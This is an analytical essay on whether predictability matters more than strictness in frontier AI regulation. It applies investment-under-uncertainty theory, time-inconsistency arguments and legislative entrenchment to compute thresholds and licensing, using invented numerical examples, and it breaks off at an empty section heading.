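# Is Predictability More Important than Strictness in Frontier AI Regulation?

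## Strictness and predictability as separate properties of a rule

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. Legislators mostly argue about how much to demand of developers, but they also decide, often without discussing it, how well developers can foresee those demands. Economists have found that firms often invest less when they cannot tell what the rules will be, and some writers on AI policy now conclude that predictability matters more than leniency.

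Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) make the claim most directly. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, they argue that regulatory uncertainty disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does. They define regulatory uncertainty as firms not knowing what the rules are, or how officials will apply and enforce them. The commentary responds to an executive order by President Trump against "burdensome" state AI laws. They point out that studies of regulation disagree. Much of that work concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. One paper on 61 countries found that profits fell by an average of 8% at firms with heavy exposure to EU markets, while other researchers found new demand for privacy technology. Studies of uncertainty, by contrast,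 repeatedly find lower investment, especially among smaller firms.

If studies of uncertainty agree and studies of regulation do not, this evidence shows that the harm from uncertainty is more consistent, but not necessarily larger. One severe rule could reduce investment more than any amount of uncertainty about a mild one. The GDPR findings are also hard to attribute to strictness alone, since Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that firms moved from radical to incremental products partly because they were unsure how to comply. The evidence on uncertainty is not fully consistent either. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies do not necessarily postpone investment when regulation is uncertain. Some go ahead to secure competitive resources, to make use of complementary ones, or to relieve institutional pressure. AI companies that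 compete for chips and electricity might do the same.

### The terms of frontier AI law

There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions: some compare a model with the best of its time, some add dangerous capabilities as a criterion, and some measure computation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which is adequate for most purposes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold, because the frontier moves. Leaving the threshold open works for a research report but is awkward for a statute, because a developer needs to know whether the law covers a model before spending the money to train it.

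This explains the interest in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one step of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that recurs in AI law, would take 10,000 of these chips a little over five weeks at full speed.

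A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that brings a legal duty into force. A compute threshold is a trigger set at some amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler favour it as an initial filter because developers can estimate compute cheaply and before training begins. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and would base the choice of safeguards mostly on closer tests of the model.

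A developer cannot tell how strict a law is from its trigger alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in proposals for international AI agreements. One proposal would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Two others would start licensing or monitoring at 10²⁵ FLOP and ban training only at 10²⁷.

Licensing means that a developer needs official approval before training, using or releasing a model. Discretion is an official's power to decide case by case without a binding published test. It comes in degrees. The law-reporting body ICLR notes that legislation usually limits a discretionary power, and that officials may have to give reasons that a court can review. One law can contain all of these. Quartz (2026) reported that under a proposal Anthropic published in June 2026, a numerical trigger would determine which models are covered, and the government could then block or delay releases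 that pose catastrophic risks.

### Four hypothetical rules

Strictness is how much a rule demands or forbids. One can measure it by the conduct it rules out or by the cost of complying, much as the OECD's *Do environmental policies matter for productivity growth* defines the stringency of environmental policy as the cost it adds to polluting. Predictability is how well a firm can foresee what a rule will require and when, how officials will apply it, and whether it will last. Four hypothetical rules show that the two properties can vary independently.

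| | Easy to foresee | Hard to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statute sets the counting method and runs for ten years. | Nobody may release a frontier model until a minister is satisfied that it is safe. The statute sets no test and no deadline. |
| Mild | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must file a two-page notice within 30 days, on a form printed in the statute. | Developers of "highly capable" models must publish "appropriate" safety information. An agency will define both terms later and may revise them every year. |

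The training cap is strict enough that it could end a company's main project, but a lawyer could easily explain what it requires. Although the duty to publish demands little, it is less predictable because no one can tell who must comply.

Strictness and predictability are not completely separate. A rule that is hard to predict has no single level of strictness. If the minister might approve a model in a week or refuse it for two years, the developer has to plan around some average of the outcomes it thinks possible. A mild rule also limits how much harm uncertainty can do, at least while the law stands. Under the worst reading of the duty to publish, the developer has to write a longer document. Uncertainty about a mild rule becomes much more harmful when a firm suspects that something harsher will replace it, which is why having no rule can be less predictable than having a severe one.

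Environmental economists have drawn the same distinction. Haščič, Johnstone and Kalamova (2009), in *Environmental Policy Flexibility, Search and Innovation*, list stringency and certainty as separate characteristics of a policy, and think that a policy with both is more likely to induce innovation. They use data on environmental patents from 73 countries to test a different characteristic, the freedom to choose how to comply. So their paper supports the distinction but does not measure certainty's effect on innovation.

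### Four parts of predictability

A developer may be sure about one aspect of a law and in the dark about another. It helps to take the doubts apart.

One kind of uncertainty concerns what the rule requires. Words like "appropriate" leave this open. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, traces widespread uncertainty to the difficulty of turning abstract legal requirements into tests that engineers can run.

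Predictability also depends on knowing when the rule applies, meaning both its start date and its trigger. A numerical threshold only partly settles the trigger. Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, and they disagree with the AI Act's preamble about whether to count work done after the main training run. A developer near the threshold may not know which side it is on.

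Predictability also depends on officials, because the same office can treat two companies with similar models differently under the same text. *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's survey of options for governing generative AI, predicts that enforcement will prove at least as important as legislation. The "uncertainty" in its title is the government's uncertainty about the technology, rather than developers' uncertainty about the rules, but the first can lead to the second. Officials who do not yet know which dangers are real have good reason to keep their options open, which makes it harder for developers to plan.

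The last part is whether the rule will survive. A court may strike it down, a legislature may repeal it, or a new government may stop enforcing it. Careful drafting can reduce the legal risk but can't control who wins the next election. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) includes political or legal challenges to policies already in force in its definition of uncertainty, along with political debate over proposals and ambiguity in complex designs.

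Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen's formal definition covers content and the conduct of officials, while their recommendations also call for stable national laws. The difference matters because unclear content and unstable laws need different remedies. An agency can quickly clarify a law's content with a guidance document, but that document won't keep the law in force.

### Fixed and contingent rules

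A rule can be predictable even if what it requires changes with circumstances. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) illustrates this with houses built on floodplains. Under a fixed rule, the government never pays flood relief, while under a contingent rule it pays every victim up to 10% of the damaged property's value. Homeowners know what to expect under either rule. Under discretion, officials decide after each flood, and homeowners who have seen earlier bailouts will expect another, whatever the officials announce beforehand.

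The best-known contingent rule comes from central banking. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the short-term interest rate that the US Federal Reserve steers:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the interest rate, p is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which national output exceeds its trend. With output on trend and inflation at 2%, the formula gives a rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, it gives 7%. The rate moves a great deal, but anyone with the published statistics can work out what it should be. Taylor describes a policy rule as a contingency plan that has to stay in place for a reasonably long time, which for many purposes means several years. Taylor also allows officials some judgement in operating the rule, so it is closer to discretion than the formula suggests.

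In AI policy the counterpart is what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment, an obligation that takes effect when a predefined condition is met. A law might require stronger security for any model that passes a published test of its usefulness in making biological weapons. A developer in 2026 would know which test result brings which duty and could run the test itself, though it could not say which duties it will have in 2029. It would have to predict how its own model will perform rather than what politicians will do, which makes planning easier if the test is sound and the law stays in force.

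### The level effect and the uncertainty effect

Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on a training run that will earn $1.15 billion before the cost of complying with safety law. If compliance will certainly cost $100 million, the developer makes $50 million and goes ahead. If it will certainly cost $200 million, the developer would lose $50 million, so it cancels the run. This drop in investment is a level effect, because it comes from the expected rule becoming stricter.

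Now suppose the legislature is evenly split between a bill that costs the developer nothing and one that costs it $200 million. The expected cost is $100 million, as in the case where the developer went ahead, and training immediately still earns $50 million on average. But the developer can wait for the vote, and if it trains now, it cannot recover its billion dollars if the costly bill passes. If it waits, it trains only if the bill that costs nothing passes, so it has an even chance of earning $150 million, worth $75 million on average. It therefore waits unless the delay costs more than $25 million, which is the option value of waiting. This is an uncertainty effect, because the developer puts off investing even though the expected cost of the rule is the same.

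The same example shows why neither predictability nor strictness always matters more. A known cost of $120 million is stricter than the average of the two bills, yet the developer would invest right away because it would still make $30 million. A known cost of $160 million ends the project for good, whereas the split legislature leaves an even chance that training happens later. So certainty makes up for some extra strictness here, but how much depends on the profit margin, the spread between the bills and the losses from waiting. A company in a close race with rivals might lose far more than $25 million by waiting, in which case the split vote would not delay its investment.

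### Investment, safety and the supposed trade

All of this, like the Brookings claim, concerns investment. Whether strictness or predictability does more to protect people from harm is a separate question. The two-page notice in the table is as predictable as a law can be, but it would not by itself stop a dangerous release. A fall in investment is also not always bad, because a strict rule is working if it deters a company from training a model that would have helped someone build a weapon.

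Predictability can serve safety, since a company that expects a security requirement to last has reason to hire people and build systems to meet it. It can also hinder safety, because a promise to leave the rules alone makes an early mistake last longer. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait may leave society exposed. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary, within reasonable bounds, because it gives regulators and firms room to work out what abstract requirements mean in practice.

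A proposal to trade strictness for predictability assumes that more of one means less of the other. This may sometimes be true, since companies might be more likely to challenge a strict law in court than a mild one, a new government might repeal the strict law, or officials who want strong protection against poorly understood dangers might insist on discretion. But these are guesses about particular laws and legislatures, and they need evidence.

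Climate policy offers some evidence the other way. Diego Känzig, one of the economists behind the climate study, writes in Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* (2026) that a clear and credible tightening may reduce uncertainty, while a contested loosening may increase it. Uncertainty rose in 2009, when members of Congress introduced a bill to tighten policy with a national cap on emissions, and again in 2017, when the United States moved towards milder policy by announcing its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. The Wuppertal Institute's *EU Emissions Trading* likewise argues that a weaker European carbon market would leave firms less sure of future rules, though this is a policy argument and not a measurement. A legislature that can make a law both stricter and more durable does not have to give up protection to get stability.

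## Theory of investment when the rules may change

A developer facing a split legislature waits because it will learn something useful from the vote and can't recover the money it invests. Economists have studied this reasoning since about 1980, mostly for factories, oil and developing economies. In their models, uncertainty about future rules can delay a profitable project, but it can also have no effect or even speed the project up. The effect depends on a few assumptions, some of which fit AI developers better than others.

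### The option value of waiting

Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest in a project if the present value of its expected earnings is at least as large as its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that this rule fails when the firm cannot recover the money and could have invested later instead. The chance to invest is then similar to a financial call option, which is a right to buy a share at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so the project has to earn enough to cover the option's value as well as the direct cost. Dixit and Pindyck later developed the theory at book length in *Investment under Uncertainty*.

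An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A data centre costs 100 to build, and the company can recover none of it. On the day it opens, it will be worth 160 if the legislature passes a mild rule and 70 if it passes a strict one. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will learn the result in a year. It discounts the future at 10% a year, so 110 next year is worth 100 today.

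If the company builds now, it gets a centre worth 115 on average and makes an average profit of 15. If it waits, it builds only under the mild rule, so it has an even chance of making 60 in a year's time. That chance is worth 30 ÷ 1.1, or 27.3, today, so the company waits. The first three rows of the table compare this case with two cases in which the rule is certain. The last three rows change the numbers in the uncertain case but keep the odds even.

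| Worth of the centre | Profit from building now | Profit from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 or 70 | 15 | 27.3 | Wait |
| 112 for certain | 12 | 10.9 | Build now |
| 70 for certain | −30 | 0 | Never build |
| 300 or 70 | 85 | 90.9 | Wait |
| 160 or 95 | 27.5 | 27.3 | Build now |
| 125 or 105 | 15 | 13.6 | Build now |

Like the developer with the billion-dollar training run, the company builds immediately if the rule is settled, even if it is somewhat stricter than the average of the two bills. In this example, the legislature could tighten a settled rule until the centre was worth just over 100.

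With these numbers, the project breaks even on average if the mild rule has a one-in-three chance, but the company won't build straight away unless it is about 85% sure of that rule. At probabilities between those two, uncertainty delays a project that the business-school test would approve.

The company would rather the legislature stayed undecided, because the uncertain case is worth 27.3 to it and a certain value of 112 is worth only 12. It would accept a certain rule only if the centre were worth at least 127.3. Pindyck finds more generally that greater uncertainty raises the value of a firm's opportunities while reducing how much it invests. Pindyck's example is the oil industry of the mid-1980s, when companies paid more than ever for offshore leases even as they spent less on developing them. A company's support for a settled rule, or its opposition to one, is therefore weak evidence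 of whether that rule would make it build sooner.

### Why only bad news makes a firm wait

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980 working paper; journal version 1983) gives the basic rule for when to wait. A firm should invest now only if delay costs more than the chance that new information will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the data centre, the chance of a mistake is one half and its size is 30, so waiting saves 15 on average. Delay costs 2.7, because the company earns the mild-case profit a year late. Waiting therefore gains the company 12.3 on average.

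The choice between building now and waiting depends almost entirely on what happens if the strict rule passes. Maoz and other economists call this the "bad news principle". If the mild rule passes, the company gets its data centre either way, and waiting only delays it by a year. If the strict rule passes, a company that built early loses 30, while one that waited still has its 100.

The lower half of the table shows how lopsided the effect is. Raising the centre's value under the mild rule from 160 to 300 does not get the company to build, even though it would make 85 on average from an outlay of 100. Raising the value under the strict rule from 70 to 95 does, even though the company would still lose money if that rule passed. In the last row the company cannot lose under either bill, and it builds immediately although it doesn't know which will pass. (In Bernanke's model the good outcomes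 drop out altogether, because delay adds a set amount to the building cost. Here they matter a little, since it costs more to delay a more valuable centre. The mild-case value would have to exceed 430 before the company stopped waiting.)

A legislature that wants prompt investment therefore doesn't have to settle every detail. It would do better to credibly limit how bad the outcome can be for the company than to make the best outcome more generous. But officials may impose strict rules because they have found something dangerous. A promise never to impose such rules would speed up investment by giving up protection when the public needs it most.

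Uncertainty can delay investment even when the wrong choice would still make money. Bernanke gives the example of a country that imports energy just after its suppliers have formed a cartel. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. Both kinds always earn something, while idle funds earn nothing. Investors may still build neither kind until they learn whether the cartel will last, and then build a great deal at once. An AI company might be in a similar position if it knew it would build a secure data centre but did not know which of two incompatible security standards the law would require.

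Uncertainty also delays investment only if it is likely to clear up reasonably soon. Bernanke notes that uncertainty unlikely to shrink in the near future does not affect the decision, because the firm has nothing to wait for. If the data-centre company had to wait eight years for the result, with the other numbers unchanged, waiting would be worth 14.0, so the company would build now.

### Rules that may not last

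Doubt that never clears up can still put a firm off, because the firm expects to lose money sooner or later. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, examined indebted governments that had reformed their economies and seen disappointingly little private investment in return. In the model, an investor can leave capital where it earns a yearly return of r*, or move it into the sector that the reform favours. There it earns r − t, where t is the tax or other burden that remains. Moving in costs ε and moving out again costs θ, both as a share of the capital. The investor discounts the future at a rate ρ, and π is the yearly chance that the government reverses the reform. If a reversal would drive the investor out, moving in is worthwhile only when

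(r − t) − r* ≥ ρε + π(ε + θ)

The left side is the extra return the investor earns each year. The right side is the yearly cost of having moved in, plus the expected yearly loss from a reversal. Rodrik assumes that moving capital in and out costs a total of three-quarters of its value. A 10% chance of reversal then deters as much investment as a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the yearly return, and a 20% chance deters as much as a tax of 15 points.

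The same formula can compare a harsh policy that is certain to last with a milder one that may be reversed. A reform that raises the investor's yearly return by 10 percentage points, an increase Rodrik considers very large, makes investment more attractive only if the chance of reversal is below 13.3%. So a mild law can deter more investment than a strict one if investors doubt that the mild law will last. This is the closest the theory comes to supporting the Brookings claim that uncertainty does more damage than regulation.

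But much of this effect comes from a harsher expected policy rather than from uncertainty itself. The term π(ε + θ) is an ordinary expected loss, and an investor who thinks the government may bring back a harsh policy faces a harsher policy on average than the current law suggests. Rodrik shows that credibility matters a great deal, but not that a wider spread around the same average matters. The comparison also assumes that the old, harsh policy was perfectly secure, which Rodrik admits makes the examples somewhat contrived. A strict AI law that half the legislature wants to repeal would not be secure in this way.

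Rodrik also finds that expectations can be self-fulfilling. A reform becomes more likely to fail if investors stay away because they expect it to fail. If enough of them invest early, their capital may stay even after a reversal, provided the reversal is too small to justify the cost of leaving.

### Rivals and long construction times

So far the data-centre company could wait without losing customers to rivals. Suppose instead that rivals sign up some of its customers if it opens a year late, which reduces the centre's value. If the centre loses 10% of its value, it is worth 144 under the mild rule, waiting is worth 20, and the company still waits. If it loses 20%, the centre is worth 128 and waiting is worth only 12.7, so the company builds now. With the same two bills and the same odds, rivalry changes the decision once the loss exceeds about 17%.

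Whether a firm delays investment when the rules may change can depend on what economists call pre-emption, which means investing early so that a competitor cannot get there first. *Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) models a firm that knows a one-time tax change is coming but not what the new rate will be. The firm's best response always includes a period without investment, followed by a boom that is larger if the tax turns out to be low. This result requires that the project belong to the firm, like a plot of land that only one developer can build on. If several firms could take up the same project immediately, competition to be first would rule out any delay. A moderate risk of losing the project would not overturn the result.

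Pindyck's general model gives a sense of how gradual the effect is. It lets a project's value move up and down continuously, and finds that a firm should invest once the value reaches

V* = I × β ÷ (β − 1)

where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here, I is the cost of the project, r is the risk-free interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and δ is the yearly cost of delay as a share of that value. With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If σ rises to 30%, the required value rises to about 2.8 times the cost. If σ stays at 20% but δ doubles to 8%, the required value falls to about 1.4 times the cost.

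Pindyck notes that δ can stand for competitors entering the market or adding capacity. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* also treats expected entry as a higher cost of waiting, and adds that the risk of sudden entry leads firms to invest earlier too. It regards both approaches as limited because neither explains why competitors enter. In a game between firms, each firm's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, and an investment it cannot undo may influence its rivals. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* describes this as a well-established view in competitive analysis. An AI company that has visibly sunk money into a site might discourage others from building nearby, in which case being unable to back out is partly an advantage.

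Uncertainty still does harm when rivalry pushes companies to build early. The company that loses 20% by waiting builds now, and half the time it ends up with a centre worth 70 that cost 100. Investment figures would not show this harm, though some of the money would have been better spent elsewhere. The company would also have a strong reason to lobby against the strict rule before the vote.

Long construction times can also favour starting now, if the company can stop partway. Suppose opening a year late still costs 10%, the case in which the company waited, but the centre now takes an extra year to build. The company pays 10 to start work on the site and the remaining 90 a year later, by which time it knows the rule. If it starts now and the strict rule passes, it walks away having lost only 10. Otherwise, it finishes the centre and opens a year sooner than if it had waited. Starting now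 is worth 21.8 and waiting 17.8, so it starts. This would not work if the company had to commit the whole 100 at the outset.

### When uncertainty speeds up investment or hardly matters

Some economists have found reasons for firms to invest more when conditions are volatile. *Policy Risk and the Business Cycle* (Born and Pfeifer, 2011) explains the best-known reason, often called the Oi-Hartman-Abel effect. A firm with a fixed amount of equipment can hire more workers when prices are high and fewer when they are low, so it gains more from a price rise than it loses from an equal fall. Volatility therefore raises its average profit and the return on its equipment. For instance, if profit grew with the square of the price, a price equally likely to be 50 or 150 would bring in 25% more profit on average than a steady price of 100.

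The effect depends on a firm being able to expand and contract easily in a competitive market. A cloud company that rents out chips might come close when demand fluctuates. It is harder to see how the effect would apply to a ban on training, because the company can't make up for a forbidden model by making more of an allowed one. Born and Pfeifer also point out that equipment with some resale value gives its owner an option to sell, which becomes more valuable as uncertainty rises. For the data centre, resale or reuse would raise the value under the strict rule, and the table shows that raising it from 70 to 95 is enough for construction to start.

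Firms can also learn by investing. Bernanke's main model assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone invests, but he mentions learning-by-doing as a reason uncertainty might sometimes encourage investment. This could matter for a new AI licence. If nobody knows how officials will read the law until a developer submits a model, the industry learns nothing by waiting unless some company goes first.

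Whether policy changes gradually or suddenly also matters. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1999) compares taxes that drift continuously, as in Pindyck's general model, with taxes that jump from one regime to another. When taxes jump, the expectation of a switch can reduce the gain from delay, and firms may invest sooner as tax policy becomes more uncertain.

Adding a tax credit to the invented example shows how this can happen. The government now pays 20 towards any data centre. If the credit is certain to last, building now is worth 35 and waiting for the vote on the safety rule is worth 36.4, so the company waits. If there is an even chance that the credit will disappear within the year, whatever happens to the safety rule, waiting is worth only 31.8, so the company builds now even though the safety rule is still uncertain.

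The company hurries because today's terms are better than those it expects next year. If the credit were equally likely to vanish or to double to 40, its average would still be 20, but the company would go back to waiting, which would then be worth 38.6. Safety law can create the same incentive to hurry if it exempts models released before it takes effect. A company's choice between investing now and waiting therefore depends greatly on whether investing now would lock in the current rules. In the original example it wouldn't, because the strict rule would also apply to a centre already built.

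The effect may also be small across a whole economy. Born and Pfeifer (2014) measured how uncertainty about US fiscal and monetary policy changed over time and put the result into a statistical model of the economy. They found a moderate amount of policy risk and concluded that uncertainty by itself was unlikely to play a major role in booms and recessions, because the shocks were too small and the economy did not amplify them enough. According to the earlier 2011 version of the paper, part of the reason is that the central bank responds quickly when uncertainty reduces spending and offsets much of the fall.

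Fernandez-Villaverde, Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2013) used a similar kind of model and reached a gloomier conclusion. They found that fiscal uncertainty can do sizable damage, particularly when interest rates are near zero and the central bank has little room to cut them. But about half of the damage came from firms raising their prices further above cost, rather than from firms waiting, as the data-centre company does.

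Neither result transfers easily to frontier AI. A central bank will not cut interest rates because a few AI developers are unsure about a licensing law, so those developers would lack the cushion that Born and Pfeifer describe. Uncertainty could therefore have a large effect on one industry while barely changing national output. Born and Pfeifer's findings are still evidence against claims that policy uncertainty in general greatly slows the economy. Such models also depend on their assumptions, and studies of actual investment are a better guide to the size of the effect.

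### Which conditions a frontier developer meets

Together, these models imply that uncertainty about a rule should reduce investment when the firm can't recover its money, would regret the investment under some possible version of the rule, and will learn the outcome soon enough to make waiting worthwhile. The firm must also be able to wait without losing much to rivals, and be unable to lock in today's terms by acting early.

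A training run meets the first condition almost perfectly, since nobody can sell back computation already done. A data centre meets it less well because, if a new law restricted training, the owner could still use the chips to run existing models or rent them out, unless the law restricted those uses too. Uncertainty about AI rules should therefore discourage investment in a single very large training run more than investment in the data centre that houses it.

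Whether a developer would regret investing depends on which rules it thinks are possible. Doubt about the wording of a disclosure form matters little, as in the last row of the table, because neither outcome would cost the developer much. But a cap on training, or a licence that officials might refuse, could make a finished model worthless to its owner. A developer can delay investing until a scheduled vote or a regulator's deadline has passed. General unease about what politicians might do in the next decade gives it no such date to wait for, but can still lower the return it expects, as in Rodrik's model.

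Frontier developers differ most from the firms in the simple theory because they have rivals. Several companies can attempt the next large model, so the opportunity isn't exclusive in Stokey's sense, and a model that comes out a year late may well lose more than 17% of its value. The theory therefore gives no strong reason to expect uncertain rules to slow the leading companies' investment in new models. It gives a better reason to expect delay from firms with less to fear from competitors. For example, an electricity company with a local monopoly can wait to see whether a data centre's owner will be allowed to run it before building a power line that only the data centre needs.

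Spending on safety is also an investment, but companies face much less competitive pressure to make it early, because no rival will take the opportunity away while they wait. Suppose that a security system costs 10 and will save the company 24 if the law comes to require it, but is otherwise useless. If the odds are even and the company will know the outcome in a year, installing the system now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.4. A developer could therefore rush ahead with training while putting off security measures that a future law might demand. A settled requirement would bring those measures forward even if it didn't change the pace of training. The argument is weaker for measures that pay for themselves, such as those that stop thieves from copying a valuable model.

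## Theory of when a regulator should bind itself

Predictable requirements can lead companies to spend on security earlier, but only if they believe the requirements will last. A government may sincerely promise to keep the requirements and later have good reason to change them, and sometimes the public is better off if it does. Whether a regulator should bind itself therefore depends on what it expects to learn. For frontier AI, what it can expect to learn depends largely on how well anyone can measure a model's danger.

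### Promises that governments later have reason to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule. An older argument for rules was that officials do not know enough about the effects of their policies. Kydland and Prescott assume that officials know these effects exactly and that everyone agrees on the goal. Discretion can still do worse, because people decide what to do today partly by predicting what the government will do tomorrow.

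Patents are one of Kydland and Prescott's examples in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977). Once an invention exists, society gains most if everyone may copy it. But a government that always did what was best at that point would never enforce a patent, and there would be fewer inventions to copy. Kydland and Prescott suspected that something similar was happening to oil in the 1970s. Supporters of a tax on "excessive" oil profits were right that it would not affect past investment, but companies that expected more such taxes would invest less in new supplies.

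Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance is not the best one to carry out later. In the simplest version, the government chooses one policy now and another later, and companies make their first choices based on what they expect the later policy to be. By the time the government chooses the later policy, companies have already made those choices, so it ignores how the expected policy affected them. This does no harm if expectations don't affect companies' early choices, or if those choices don't matter to society. The first exception may apply to the race to train new models, but it applies much less to spending on security, so the case for commitment is stronger for security.

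Time inconsistency can undermine threats as well as promises. Suppose a law states that officials will withdraw any model whose developer skipped the required safety tests. If a developer skips them and a hundred million people come to depend on the model, officials may prefer to impose a fine instead, and a developer who foresees this has less reason to run the tests. Kydland and Prescott make the same point with houses on flood plains. So commitment can protect the public from unsafe conduct by developers, in addition to protecting developers from the government.

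Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, because people can easily see when officials depart from them. They also suggest making rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", for instance by delaying new monetary and fiscal rules for two years. Two years is a long time in frontier AI, and emergencies are the cases that worry people most. But their argument also supports binding rules that vary with circumstances, since they mention in a footnote that policies can depend on things people can observe.

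### What a legislature can promise

A legislature has difficulty making such a commitment because the next legislature can usually repeal whatever it enacts. Souter (1996), writing for a plurality of the US Supreme Court in *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, traces this principle to the English jurist William Blackstone, who reasoned that a later parliament has the same authority as an earlier one. American courts accept the principle for general legislation but allow some exceptions. In 1810, for example, the Supreme Court stopped Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had granted.

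The *Winstar* case shows another way to make a promise credible. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *United States v. Winstar Corp*, many American savings banks were failing in the 1980s, and regulators encouraged investors and healthier banks to take them over. In return, regulators let the buyers count an accounting item called supervisory goodwill towards their legally required capital. Congress ended this in 1989, which left three of the buyers short of capital, and the government took over two of them.

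The buyers won in court. They argued that the government had agreed to bear the risk of a change in the rules and so owed them damages, but they did not ask for an exemption from the new law. Souter accepted that such an agreement leaves Congress free to legislate. A company demanding a rebate under a promised tax exemption would be in a different position, because paying the rebate would block the power to tax. Courts would enforce that promise only if the government had made it in unmistakable terms.

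A government could make a similar agreement with AI developers, promising to compensate them if it tightened the law within, say, five years. Developers could plan around the current rules, and the legislature could still respond to new dangers. But taxpayers would be paying companies to stop doing something dangerous, and a government facing large payments might respond too slowly.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, would let legislatures bind their successors directly, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal. They acknowledge that other legal scholars almost universally reject this. One reason they give for allowing it is predictability. They argue that ordinary statutes are already a compromise, because they neither expire at the end of each session nor last forever, and that a legislature may reasonably want more stability in some areas.

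Posner and Vermeule also describe a weaker kind of entrenchment that US law already allows. When Congress needed to close military bases, it let an outside body choose which ones, which made backing out harder without forbidding it. An independent AI agency might similarly add some stability. Any such arrangement can still be evaded. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that cannot repeal a ban on bicycles in a park and so orders the park police to ignore cyclists. An AI law could likewise remain in force while its agency lost the staff to enforce it.

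*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* points out that when a large change to a law is about as hard to make as a small one, an outdated law needs a major revision, but entrenchment encourages only minor ones. AI law could easily be in this position, since a new type of model may make its categories useless all at once.

### Keeping options open when harm is permanent

The best-known economic argument for flexibility comes from conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone might develop but could never return to its natural state. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. A planner either develops the land now or preserves it, and learns before the second period how valuable each use will be. The two choices are worth

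V(develop) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

V(preserve) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, 1 means developed and 0 means preserved, θ is what the planner learns in between, and E is the average over what θ might turn out to be. Only the second line contains a maximum, because a planner who has preserved the land can still choose. The value of keeping that choice is

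E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

This is the average result of choosing after learning, minus the best average result of choosing beforehand. It is never negative, even for a planner who does not mind risk. Fisher shows that it is formally the same as the option value that gives investors a reason to wait. The same uncertainty can therefore give a company a reason to postpone building and a regulator a reason to postpone permission.

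Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is the closest thing in AI to developing the land. Once people have downloaded them, nobody can take them back. A regulator who forbids publication this year can allow it next year, so the argument favours starting with a restriction and relaxing it if the model turns out to be safe.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that a regulator who waits is also keeping an option open, because governments rarely remove regulations. This is a fair point about laws that give powerful groups a reason to defend them. But a bad restriction is still easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model. A legislature can repeal the restriction, even if it seldom does, but it cannot recall every copy of the model. The case for waiting is much stronger for rules about paperwork, because going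 without them causes no permanent harm.

Waiting is also useful only if the regulator learns something from it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. A temporary restriction on a model is therefore hard to justify on these grounds unless somebody is using the time to study the model.

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should prepare to regulate without regulating heavily yet. It proposes reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies and the effect on innovation to be negligible. They may be right about the burden of complying, but they leave out the uncertainty effect. A developer might reasonably worry about an agency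 that can act quickly and has not committed to any particular response. Limits on how often the agency may change its definitions, and by how much, would reduce that worry but make the agency somewhat less flexible.

### Precise rules and general standards

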